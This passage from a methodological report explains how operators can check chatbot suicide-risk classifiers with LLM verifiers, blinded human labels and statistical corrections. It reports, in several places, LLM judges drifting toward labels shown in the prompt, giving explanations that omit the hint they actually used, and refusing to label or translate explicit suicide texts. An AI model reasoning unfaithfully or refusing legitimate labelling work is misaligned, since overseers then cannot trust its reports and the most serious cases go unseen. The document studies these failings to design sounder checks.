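Azure and Llama Guard flagged memes labeled at the lowest level about as often as memes that expressed a wish to be dead. Some of those lowest-level flags may be justified, since a meme can upset viewers without expressing a wish to die, and the dataset has no labels for harm to viewers. But a verifier looking for suicidal thoughts would have to reject many of the flags, and it would never see the many memes that the two systems missed.

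Six large language models then assigned levels to 208 test memes, using both the picture and the words. Adding examples to the prompt raised the average F1 across levels for four of the six. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 66% to 72%, and Qwen3-VL, a much smaller model, improved from 42% to 53%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at about 62%, and Llama 3.2 Vision got worse.

These scores depend on the annotators' assumption that a meme reflects its poster's feelings unless it indicates otherwise, which an operator might not share. A model that treats a dark joke as only a joke is therefore scored as underrating it, although the same answer could be correct under a definition that requires the writer to mean it. The annotators also agreed on severity at a kappa of only 0.65, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable readings.

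Models have trouble with slang they don't know, and machine translation makes this worse. People often write about suicide in abbreviations to get past moderators. In *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus* (2026), medical experts labeled 452 Korean posts by how much harm they could do to readers, and GPT-4 translated the posts into English. Among the 111 posts in the two most serious categories, the researchers found 30 mistranslations of abbreviations, slang and other specialist terms, including an abbreviation for suicide that GPT-4 translated as an ordinary phrase about work.

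GPT-4 recognized 62% of the posts in the most serious category in Korean, but only 32% in translation. For GPT-3.5, the share fell from 59% to 13%. If an operator translates messages before passing them to the classifier and the verifier, both will miss the same cases.

The researchers also tested how much detail a prompt needs. With only the names of the five categories, GPT-3.5 found 66% of the posts in the two most serious ones. Adding a short description of each category lowered this to 58%, so a brief definition may be worse than none. Names and descriptions for 25 subcategories raised it to 87%. Precision also rose, from about 26% to about 45% as calculated from the F1 scores, so the improvement did not come from flagging posts indiscriminately.

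Part of a post's meaning can also be in a picture that the verifier never receives. On 113 Korean posts with images, GPT-4 Turbo found 76% of the seriously harmful ones from the text alone, 82% when it also had image descriptions written by a model, and 95% when people had corrected those descriptions. The percentages are consistent with a total of only 22 seriously harmful posts, so correcting the descriptions helped GPT-4 Turbo find about three more.

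### Indirect statements

Models can also miss how serious a statement is when it is figurative. Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, the best model at rating severity, underrated figurative memes more often than literal ones. The effect was clearest for metaphors, though there were few of them. It persisted even when the model had correctly identified the figure of speech, so telling a model to watch for metaphors may not be enough for it to judge how serious they are.

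With a more sensitive prompt, GPT-5 found nearly all of Song and colleagues' indirect posts, but it also wrongly flagged many more ordinary ones.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, appear to show that most models miss suicidal ideation that is only implied. They had a language model write texts that combined thinking patterns psychologists associate with suicide risk with a source of stress, such as unemployment, but did not mention suicide directly. They kept 1,308 texts that two annotators agreed contained suicidal ideation. Eight models then replied to the texts, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply was suitable. Gemini 1.5 Pro replied suitably to 86% of the texts, and the other seven models to between 36% and 64%.

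However, a model can recognize the danger and still give an unsuitable reply, because GPT-4 also marked replies unsuitable if they offered only general reassurance. Li and colleagues repeated the test with a hint that the person was expressing existential concerns and needed a careful response. Harmful replies became rarer for seven of the eight models, but suitable replies also became rarer for six. If recognition had been the main problem, a hint should have made suitable replies more common, although this hint did not mention suicide either.

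The study is therefore indirect evidence about a verifier. It also includes no non-suicidal texts, so we can't tell from it how many gloomy but harmless messages a model would have to flag to catch the indirectly suicidal ones.

### Serious cases rated too low, mild ones too high

Some operators ask for a level of risk instead of a yes or no. *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models’ recognition of veteran suicide risk* (Lauderdale, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and Google Gemini in July 2024 on four invented descriptions of US veterans. Each model rated each description ten times, using a risk table from the US veterans' health service. The researchers compared these ratings with those of 42 clinicians from an earlier study.

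On a scale from 1 to 9, the clinicians gave the veteran with the most acute risk an average of 8.7, and the models gave him 8.2. For the veteran with the least acute risk, the clinicians' average was 5.8 and the models' was 7.6. The gap between the two cases was 2.9 points for the clinicians but only 0.6 for the models.

The models still ranked those two veterans correctly, and an operator can partly correct for a narrow range of ratings by changing the threshold. A cutoff of 7 separates the two cases on the clinicians' ratings, but both pass it on the models' ratings. A cutoff of 7.9 would separate them on the models' averages. No cutoff would have helped much with ChatGPT-3.5, which gave nearly every veteran a 7 for acute risk (mean 7.05, standard deviation 0.22). ChatGPT-4o recommended hospital for all four veterans every time.

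The study covers only four cases, so it can't show how common these errors are. Underrating the most serious case by half a point is a smaller error than overrating the mildest by 1.8 points, at least when the rating decides only who gets a closer look.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in memes, where models tended to rate low levels too high and high levels too low. Random errors would produce some of this pattern, because a model can't rate a meme below the lowest level or above the highest. That does not explain the error in rating the veteran with the least acute risk, because the clinicians' rating of 5.8 left more room below it than above.

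Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* and reached the stronger conclusion that chatbots agree with experts at the extremes of risk but fail to distinguish the levels between. The main evidence is a study of 9,000 replies to 30 questions about suicide. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answered very-low-risk questions differently from very-high-risk ones, but the researchers found no clear difference between their answers to low-, medium- and high-risk questions. However, deciding whether to answer a question is a different task from labeling the person who asked it. The review also includes the veteran study, in which the clearest disagreements about acute risk were at the extremes.

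The review's abstract also reports that models systematically underestimate risk, but the studies it describes found errors in both directions. An early version of ChatGPT underestimated the risk of suicide attempts, while ChatGPT-4 estimated that risk about as professionals did but exaggerated suicidal thoughts. An operator therefore can't correct every model by raising its ratings. Elbarbary and colleagues also excluded models that only label text, which is what a verifier does.

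### Leniency toward poor replies

After confirming a flag, an operator may ask the model whether the chatbot replied well. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, tested this skill with the SIRI-2, a questionnaire used in training counselors. It contains 24 remarks by imaginary patients, each followed by two possible replies. The test-taker rates each reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score is the total distance from the ratings of a panel of suicide experts, so a lower score is better.

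| | Average excess over experts' ratings | Correlation with experts | Total distance from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.96 | 36.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.93 | 45.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.81 | 54.5 |

All three models were too lenient. ChatGPT-4o rated 40 of the 48 replies higher than the experts did. Across the whole test, its average excess adds up to about 41.5 points of its total distance of 45.7 from the experts' ratings. Gemini's adds up to about 35 of 54.5, so it made more mistakes unrelated to leniency. Subtracting a fixed amount from every rating would therefore help more with ChatGPT-4o than with Gemini.

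Leniency matters most when an operator counts how many replies were acceptable. The experts' average rating was −0.20, or slightly inappropriate, and ChatGPT-4o's was +0.67. If every rating above zero counted as a pass, ChatGPT-4o would probably pass some replies that the experts would fail.

In an earlier study, counselors with master's degrees had an average distance of 54.7 on this test before training and 41.0 after, so Claude did better than the trained counselors. But the test dates from 1997, so the models' training data may include discussions of it.

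### Language, gender and age

The Korean study is direct evidence that translation harms detection, but it doesn't show whether models are worse at detecting suicidal text in Korean than in English, because all the posts were written in Korean and the English versions contained GPT-4's translation errors. Clova X, a model trained on Korean, detected a larger share of the harmful posts than GPT-4 did but was less accurate overall. A model trained on the language may therefore still need a better prompt or a different threshold.

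None of the 11 studies reviewed by Elbarbary and colleagues tested a chatbot across cultures, and the studies of memes, veterans and Korean posts did not compare dialects of one language. An operator whose users write in several dialects would need human labels for each, because a verifier could do well on average while regularly misreading one group.

The evidence on gender and age comes from two studies in which Shinan-Altman and colleagues varied the details of invented case descriptions, as summarized by Lauderdale and colleagues. One found no significant differences by gender. In the other, age made no difference, but gender did when the character had attempted suicide before. For characters with that history, ChatGPT-4 gave higher estimates of the risk of an attempt for women, while ChatGPT-3.5 gave higher estimates of serious attempts and suicidal thoughts for men.

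Because the people are fictional, nobody can check which estimates were right. The gender difference changed direction from one version of ChatGPT to the next, so operators have to repeat any test for gender bias when the model changes. The later study can't isolate the effect of gender, because its four veterans also differed in age, ethnicity and risk. A cleaner test would change only the words that reveal gender in a real message and check whether the verdict changed.

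### A verifier that has seen the label

People's estimates tend to move toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this anchoring. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The estimates were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

Language models can behave similarly when a prompt includes an earlier verdict. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts included a previous score that the researchers drew at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven models gave lower scores on average when they saw this score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while Llama 3.1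 8B's scores hardly changed.

The same researchers ran a test that closely resembles checking a classifier's flags. A small language model had sorted 441 marketing messages into compliant, borderline and prohibited, and 219 of its labels matched the human labels. GPT-4.1 then labeled the messages again, with or without an earlier label in the prompt. For the 222 messages the small model got wrong, the earlier label was the small model's own. For the other 219, the researchers substituted a wrong label to see whether GPT-4.1 would adopt it.

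| | No earlier label shown | Wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's errors that GPT-4.1 corrected | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| Classifier's errors that GPT-4.1 repeated | 65.8% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4.1's accuracy where the classifier had been right | 76.3% | 68.5% |

Showing the label roughly halved the number of corrections. If a verifier of suicide flags behaved the same way, it would uphold 326 of 400 wrong flags with the label shown. With the label hidden, it would still uphold 263, because the two systems share many errors.

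GPT-4.1 may have been easy to sway because the task was hard for it. When the prompt didn't include an earlier label, it was right on about 215 of the 441 messages, slightly fewer than the classifier it was checking. A verifier that is more accurate on suicidal text might depend less on the label. The prompts with a label also included a revision number, so the label may not account for the whole effect.

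One of the two remedies Kapetanovic and colleagues tried was a warning to disregard earlier scores and labels. When GPT-4.1 saw the classifier's wrong label with this warning, it corrected 22.5% of the classifier's errors, about as many as with no label and no warning. It also adopted the substituted label less often, in 7 of the 163 cases it would otherwise have got right, compared with 17 of 167 without the warning. But on a separate scoring task, the same kind of warning did not reduce the effect.

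The other remedy was to ask the model for step-by-step reasoning. With no label shown, this raised the share of the classifier's errors that the model corrected from 21.6% to 36.9%, but lowered its accuracy on the messages the classifier had got right from 76.3% to 68.0%. With the label shown, the model corrected only 22.5% of the errors. The simplest safeguard is to leave the label out of the prompt.

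A warning may work by making the model ignore the extra information. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), language models judged whether documents were up to date, sometimes with an accompanying record. The record made them miss problems that they had caught from the text alone. When the researchers warned the models that the record was incomplete or gave it less authority, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude caught most of those problems again, but the false alarms that the record had prevented also returned. An operator wants the verifier to ignore the classifier's label, but a verifier that also ignored the user's earlier messages would lose useful context.

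In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied whether a label also changes the reasons a model gives. Models compared summaries under correct labels, reversed labels, meaningless badges or no labels, and their verdicts and explanations moved substantially toward the labels. The effect was smaller when the model first wrote notes on each criterion, quoting the source, and then had to base its scores and final choice only on those notes, without changing them. A model that checks suicide flags could similarly quote the words that express a wish to die, or record that there are none, before it gives a verdict.

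A prompt can reveal the classifier's label without stating it. For example, the question "Is this flag correct?" reveals that the classifier flagged the text. The judge's prompt in the Ash audit revealed that the classifier had not flagged the session.

### When the model gives no answer

A verifier sometimes returns no verdict because the model refuses to discuss suicide or a content filter blocks the text before the model reads it. Refusals are more likely when a text is explicit, and explicit texts are more likely to be true cases. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because the chance that a value is missing depends on what the value would have been. Ignoring these gaps can bias an operator's estimates, whereas gaps spread evenly across all kinds of text would only make them slightly less precise.

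Suppose 600 of 1,000 flags are correct. A verifier is right whenever it answers, but it refuses to judge 60 of the correct flags and 4 of the wrong ones. The reported precision then depends on how the operator's software treats the 64 refusals.

| Treatment of refusals | Flags counted as correct | Reported precision |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 540 of 936 | 57.7% |
| Counted as "not suicidal" | 540 of 1,000 | 54.0% |
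| Counted as "suicidal" | 604 of 1,000 | 60.4% |

The true figure is 60%, so none of the three is far wrong. But in a live second stage, counting a refusal as "not suicidal" would withhold the banner from 60 people who needed it. Keeping the classifier's flag in those cases would show only four unnecessary banners.

Language models sometimes refuse tasks in labeling studies. Chen and colleagues report that Llama 3.2 Vision refused to label several memes, which they excluded when scoring it, so its published score covers only the memes it labeled. In the Korean study, GPT-4 refused to translate two posts, one of which asked for help with suicide or self-harm. Two refusals are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that refusals can remove the most serious text from a dataset before anyone labels it.

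More is known about refusals to reply to users. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, sent eight models posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm from three datasets. Phi-4-mini refused or avoided the subject in 21% to 28% of its replies, Llama 3.1 8B in about 10% to 19%, and GPT-4o mini in 3% to 7%. The other five models rarely did so. A request for a label may produce fewer refusals than a request for a reply, so these rates are not estimates for a verifier, but they suggest that refusal depends heavily on the model.

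In the same study, telling Llama 3.1 8B which suicide-related themes a classifier had found in the Reddit posts cut its refusals from 12.9% to 1.2%. A verifier's prompt should leave this information out, because it would bring back the anchoring problem. Instructions written by clinicians also reduced refusals in the models that refused most, without revealing any labels. An operator could similarly explain why the verifier is reading such texts and what form the answer should take, and have a person review any text that still gets no answer.

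### What a model's confidence is worth

An operator could save human effort by accepting the model's confident verdicts and sending doubtful ones to a clinician. This works only if the model is right more often when it is more confident. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

A common measure is expected calibration error. The researcher groups verdicts by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

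ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of verdicts in group *b*, and *n* is the total. Suppose a verifier gives 95% confidence to 60 of its 100 verdicts and is right on 48 of them, or 80%. It gives 70% confidence to the other 40 and is right on 28, or 70%. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

A low calibration error doesn't make a verifier useful. This one is right on 76 of the 100 texts. If it had given 76% confidence to every verdict, its calibration error would be zero, but the operator couldn't tell which texts to send to a clinician. The measure is even less informative when true cases are rare. If 1% of conversations are true cases, a verifier that always answers "not suicidal" with 99% confidence has a calibration error of zero and misses every true case. Operators should therefore measure calibration separately for texts the verifier calls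 suicidal and texts it does not, and read the results alongside sensitivity.

Measurements on general tasks give little reason to rely on stated confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Models that reason before answering gave more finely graded estimates. If overconfidence also increases with difficulty on suicidal text, a verifier will be most overconfident about ambiguous messages, where a warning would be most useful.

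Confident wording is not a reliable sign of a correct answer either. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to general-knowledge questions were wrong. The rate was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin. For two Llama models, the overall rates were 39% and 49%, and their answers were about equally accurate whether the wording was confident or hesitant.

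Some newer models do better on particular tasks. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models put risk into words, gives GPT-5.4 a calibration score of 0.96 for describing how likely an event is. Most of the other models were poorly calibrated. No model, including GPT-5.4, scored above 0.40 for describing how uncertain an estimate is. These results all come from outside mental health, so an operator would have to repeat the measurement on its own flagged texts.

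Many systems also report the probability that a model assigns to each possible next token. These probabilities look more objective than a percentage the model writes out, but they can be just as misleading. In one test by Kapetanovic and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored a piece of creative writing and assigned a probability of 93% to a score of 5 and 7% to a score of 4. When the prompt for the same piece included an irrelevant low score from earlier, the probability of a 4 rose to almost 100%.

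Asking a verifier the same question ten times shows how stable its answer is, but a model can repeat a mistake as reliably as a correct answer. When McBain and colleagues repeated their test, ChatGPT-4o's ratings correlated with each other at 0.98, even though it had rated most of the replies too favorably. ChatGPT-4o was also perfectly consistent when it recommended hospital for every veteran. In the study of crisis messages, GPT-4o mini's agreement across runs was 0.94, but its agreement with the experts was only 0.645. Disagreement between runs is still useful, because it identifies texts on which the verdict depends partly on chance.

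A convincing explanation is weak evidence too. Tapwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which models used a hint to answer a question but didn't mention it in their reasoning. A verifier that rejects the flag on the student's message may explain that the writer was exaggerating about exams. If it had seen the classifier's label and upheld the flag, it could have justified that verdict just as fluently by citing a wish not to wake up. A clinician can check whether the quoted words are in the message and support the verdict, but can't tell from the explanation whether the model used them.

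An operator can use human labels to correct the verifier's stated confidence. If verdicts at 95% confidence turn out to be right 80% of the time, the operator can treat 95% as 80%. The correction should be based on texts like those the verifier will read, because one made with clearly written journal entries would probably leave the verifier overconfident on short phone messages full of slang.

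## How should a check be designed and its figures corrected?

Human labels can correct more than a verifier's stated confidence. If trained people read a few hundred randomly chosen texts, an operator can use their labels to correct the share of flags that the verifier confirms, and to estimate how many cases the classifier misses. For this to work, the operator has to plan the check before anyone starts reading:

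1. Write down what the label means, for example "the writer expresses a current wish to be dead or current thoughts of ending their own life", and which decision depends on it.
2. Draw one random sample from the flagged texts and another from the unflagged texts, and record the share taken from each group.
3. Shuffle the samples together and have trained people label them without seeing either system's label, because people who see a label tend to drift towards it.
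4. Settle on the verifier's model and prompt, then run it on all the texts, including those that people labeled.
5. Use the texts that have both kinds of label to correct the verifier's figures for the rest.
6. Report the corrected figures with confidence intervals.

The readers should see the whole conversation, even if the verifier sees only one message. If an earlier message changes the meaning of the student's joke about exams, a verifier that never saw that message is still wrong, and its answer should be counted as an error.

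The operator also needs separate human labels for improving the prompt, because a verifier whose prompt has been adjusted to match a set of labels will look more accurate on those labels than on new texts.

### How many unflagged texts must people read?

In the earlier example of 100,000 conversations, the classifier raised 1,790 flags, of which 800 were correct, and missed 200 true cases among the 98,210 unflagged conversations. The missed cases make up 0.2% of the unflagged conversations, so a reviewer who read 600 of them would expect to find about one (600 × 0.002 = 1.2). The reviewer would have a 30% chance of finding none, and by the rule of three, that result would still be consistent with up to about 490 missed cases.

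The next table shows the effect of larger samples. The last column gives the approximate 95% interval for the classifier's sensitivity, assuming that the true sensitivity is 80% and that the readers find the expected number of cases, rounded to a whole number.

| Unflagged conversations read | Expected missed cases | Chance of finding none | Interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1.2 | 30% | 47% to over 99% |
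| 1,500 | 3 | 5% | 58% to 95% |
| 5,000 | 10 | Under 0.01% | 69% to 89% |
| 15,000 | 30 | Practically zero | 74% to 86% |

Few operators can pay clinicians to read 15,000 conversations, nearly all of them unrelated to suicide. A cheaper method is to oversample the conversations most likely to be missed cases, such as those that scored just below the classifier's threshold.

Suppose the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations contain 150 of the missed cases, and the other 93,210 contain 50. People read 600 from each group. They should find about 18 cases in the first group, but will probably find none in the second, where the expected number is 0.3.

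Each conversation read in the first group represents 5,000/600, or about 8.3 conversations, and each one in the second represents about 155. The operator has to multiply the cases found in each group by that group's weight. Without the weights, an operator who found 18 cases in 1,200 readings would estimate about 1,470 missed cases instead of 200, and a sensitivity of 35% instead of 80%.

Finding 18 cases in the first group and none in the second gives a weighted estimate of 150 missed cases. A single case in the second group would raise the estimate to about 305. The method is right on average, with a standard error of about 94 cases, compared with 127 for a simple random sample of 1,200. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the second, low-scoring group. The operator still has to sample that group, because a disclosure in a private code may score close to zero.

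The operator can also form the groups from the verifier's labels. If the verifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% on the unflagged conversations, it will mark about 1,160 of them, including 180 of the 200 cases the classifier missed. Reading 600 of the marked conversations and 600 of the others would reduce the standard error to about 58. The benefit is smaller if the verifier tends to miss the same cases as the classifier.

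More elaborate versions give every text its own chance of selection. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) describes a method in which people label more of the texts a model is uncertain about, and reports savings of over 80% of the labeling budget in some experiments. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several models with different costs. The savings may be smaller for suicide flags, because language models estimate their own uncertainty poorly on hard texts. The estimates would still be valid, because the weights depend on each text's known chance of selection, not on the accuracy of the model's uncertainty.

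### Correcting a count for known error rates

An operator may want to know how common suicidal content is on its service. If a verifier labels a random sample of all texts, the share it marks as suicidal includes its false alarms and leaves out its misses. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical tests in 1978, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. If *b* is the base rate, the verifier marks a share

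*p* = Se × *b* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *b*)

where Se is its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. Solving for *b* gives

*b* = (*p* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose the verifier marks 4% of texts and has a sensitivity of 95%. The corrected rate depends heavily on its specificity:

| Specificity | Corrected base rate |
|---|---|
| 99% | 3.2% |
| 98% | 2.2% |
| 97% | 1.1% |
| 96% | 0% |
| 95% | −1.1% |

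If the verifier marks 400 of 10,000 texts and its specificity is 98%, the texts would include about 215 true cases. The verifier would have marked 204 of them, and the other 196 marks would be false alarms. At a specificity of 97%, there would be nearly 100 more false alarms, so the same 400 marks would imply about half as many true cases.

Estimating specificity this precisely takes many human labels. If people label 500 texts as not suicidal and the verifier marks 10 of them as suicidal, its estimated specificity is 98%, with a 95% interval from about 96.4% to 99.0%. The corrected base rate could then be from 0.4% to 3.2%.

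Edwards and colleagues had this problem with a survey of 225 pregnant women and girls in East Africa. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of them (5.3%), and the correction lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. The standard error of the corrected estimate was 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from no infections to a prevalence of almost 10%. Most of the uncertainty arose because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

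A negative corrected estimate means the assumed error rates don't fit the data or the count is too low by chance. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a language model that compared reviews of scientific papers. The model's specificity was 96.8%, so the researchers set the estimate to zero whenever it marked fewer than 3.2% of pairs. An operator that did the same could report that a service had no suicidal content when the method was unable to detect it.

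I doubt the correction is practical for a general chatbot. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. At that rate, a verifier with a specificity of 99.9% would raise about two false alarms for every true case it found. If the operator overestimated the verifier's specificity by 0.05 percentage points, the error in the corrected rate would be as large as the true rate. Estimating specificity to within 0.02 percentage points would take about 100,000 human-labeled messages.

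### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Precision is easier to estimate because correct flags are not rare among flags. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a general way to combine many model labels with a few human ones. The operator takes the model's estimate from the large set and subtracts the model's average error, measured on the small set that people have labeled. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation for averages and call it the "difference estimator".

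Suppose a larger service has 5,200 flags. People read 200 of them, chosen at random, and the verifier reads them all. It confirms 4,000 of the 5,000 that people did not read, or 80%. On the other 200, the labels are:

| | People uphold | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verifier upholds** | 132 | 32 | 164 |
| **Verifier rejects** | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| **Total** | 138 | 62 | 200 |

On these flags, the verifier confirms 82% and people confirm 69%, so the verifier's rate is 13 points too high. Subtracting 13 points from 80% gives an estimated precision of 67%.

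The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, which combines the uncertainty from both sets:

√(*s*²/*n* + *v*²/*N*)

Here *s*² is the variance of the verifier's errors on the *n* = 200 flags that people read, and *v*² is the variance of its labels on the other *N* = 5,000. The second term is tiny, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the 200 flags. If the verifier is often wrong in both directions, the combined estimate can be less certain than one from the human labels alone.

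A later version, called PPI++, avoids this by giving the verifier's labels a weight, *λ*:

precision = 69% + *λ* × (80% − 82%)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the verifier. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the model is biased, and a suitable weight ensures that the variance is no greater than with human labels alone. The best weight here is about 0.6. The table compares the methods on the same data:

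| Method | Estimated precision | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 80% | ±1.1 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 69% | ±6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 67% | ±5.9 points |
| PPI++ | 68% | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 64% | ±11.5 points |

Using the verifier alone gives the least accurate figure, with by far the smallest margin of error. That margin accounts only for chance in which flags were checked, not for the verifier's mistakes.

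The table also shows that this verifier adds little to the human labels. With PPI++, its 5,000 extra labels are worth about 74 more human readings, and a million would be worth only about 78. A verifier that agreed with people more often would save more work. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Poulet et al., 2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels a study needs, so an operator can find out in advance whether the verifier is worth running.

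Rogan and Gladen's correction does worst here because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is only 0.44 for this verifier, and so magnifies every error in the inputs. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this correction in large samples when people label a random part of the same data.

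With the same number of human labels, Rogan and Gladen's correction can give a less precise estimate than using the human labels alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for when this happens. If the verifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the correction improves on human labels alone only when the true share of positives is between about 17% and 83%. If both are 99%, the range widens to about 1% to 99%. The correction can therefore be useful for estimating the classifier's precision, but a service where under 1% of conversations are suicidal would do better to rely on its human readers or on PPI++.

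### When can an operator reuse old human labels?

Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan and Gladen's correction only when the human labels come from a period with a different share of true cases. Suppose a verifier upholds 95% of correct flags and 30% of wrong ones. In September, 60% of flags are correct and the verifier upholds 69%, which is 9 points too high. In August, only 30% are correct and it upholds 49.5%. Subtracting September's 9 points from August's figure gives 40.5%, which is still far too high, while Rogan and Gladen's correction gives exactly 30%.

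That advantage depends on the verifier's sensitivity and specificity staying the same. They can change a great deal with the material, as GPT-4o mini's sensitivity did between invented journals and phone entries. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested how language models grade other models' answers to biology questions. Measured by sensitivity + specificity − 1, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading one model's answers and 0.09 when grading another's. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates could rank the worse model first with high confidence.

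The same reversal could happen when an operator compares two classifiers. Suppose 60% of classifier A's flags are correct and 55% of classifier B's. The verifier confirms 95% of the correct flags from either, but it confirms only 10% of A's wrong flags and 30% of B's, because it and B both mistake dark jokes for real risk. It therefore confirms 61% of A's flags and about 66% of B's. If the operator corrects both figures with the verifier's error rates on A's flags, the results are 60% for A and 66% for B, and the operator would choose the worse classifier. People need to label some flags from each classifier so that the verifier's error rates can be measured separately.

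Checking a new verifier model or prompt takes less work because the operator can run it on texts that people have already labeled and compare its results with the old version's, text by text. The operator should repeat this test on a schedule if a supplier can update the model without changing its name. A new classifier, age group or country, or new slang, changes the texts, so people have to label new ones. Reading 50 random flags a month gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which is enough to detect a sharp drop in precision but not a slow decline.

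### Privacy and the people who read

The design depends on people reading private conversations, most of which have nothing to do with suicide. Hanson points out in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, that a system's conclusion about someone's mental state can count as protected health data under laws such as Washington's My Health My Data Act. Removing names and other identifiers helps, but it can also remove context that a reader needs, and keeping that context may let someone recognize the writer.

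Laws that let users withdraw consent can also make a sample less representative. If 5% of users withdrew and suicidal content was three times as common among them as among the remaining users, a base rate of 1% would appear as 0.91%. This error is small compared with the sampling error in most of these studies, but it would be larger if more users withdrew.

Planning also limits how much distressing text each person reads. Reading 200 flags and 1,200 unflagged conversations at two minutes each would take about 47 hours, which four people could finish in six days at two hours a day. Shuffling the two samples together hides the labels from the readers and spreads out the distressing texts. If the conversations are recent, readers may find a person in need of help whom both systems missed, so the operator should decide beforehand who will respond and how quickly.

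### What should a published result state?

A reader should be able to repeat the arithmetic. That takes more than a percentage and the name of a model:

- the definition of the label, and whether it covers past thoughts, self-injury and worries about other people
- the classifier's version and threshold, and the verifier's model, date, full prompt and access to earlier messages
- the period studied, with the number of texts and flags
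- how many texts people read from each group, how the operator chose them, and any weights
- who the readers were, what they could see and how often they agreed
- the counts for each combination of human, classifier and verifier labels, including refusals
- the raw and corrected figures, the method of correction and the confidence intervals
- who paid for the check, and whether the verifier had any part in training the classifier

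Fiedler recommends also reporting Se + Sp − 1 with its interval, and how much it differs between the systems being compared. This helps in judging whether a correction is stable, but it does not replace reporting sensitivity and specificity separately.

The service with 5,200 flags might write, "We estimate that 68% of September's flags were correct (95% interval 62% to 73%), based on 200 randomly chosen flags that two clinicians read without seeing either system's label. We did not measure how many cases the classifier missed."

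### What does California require?

California's companion-chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which may include some general-purpose ones. The law requires operators to "use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it does not define "evidence-based" or "suicidal ideation" and sets no minimum for sensitivity or precision.

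From July 1, 2027, operators must report three things each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention:

- how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year
- their protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation by users
- their protocols for preventing the chatbot from responding about suicidal ideation or actions with the user

The office will publish data from these reports, which may contain only the required information and no personal information about users. If an operator's classifier raised 1,790 flags and each triggered a referral, the operator would report 1,790 referrals whether the classifier had missed 200 cases or 2,000. The operator could also lower that number by raising the classifier's threshold, even if nothing about its users had changed. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier draft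 of the bill would have required a count of the times suicidal ideation was detected, along with regular independent audits. That count would have had the same weaknesses, but an audit could have examined the missed cases.

Hanson argues that the term "evidence-based" leaves companies guessing, because no scalable and widely validated method can predict who will harm themselves outside clinical settings. But California's wording is about measuring suicidal ideation, which is more achievable than predicting behavior. Checking against blinded human labels and publishing the check's error rates seems a reasonable way to meet the requirement, but regulators have not yet said what will be enough. Hanson also warns that missed cases will make companies' reports inaccurate. In California, even an accurate count of referrals can be a poor guide to how many users had suicidal thoughts.

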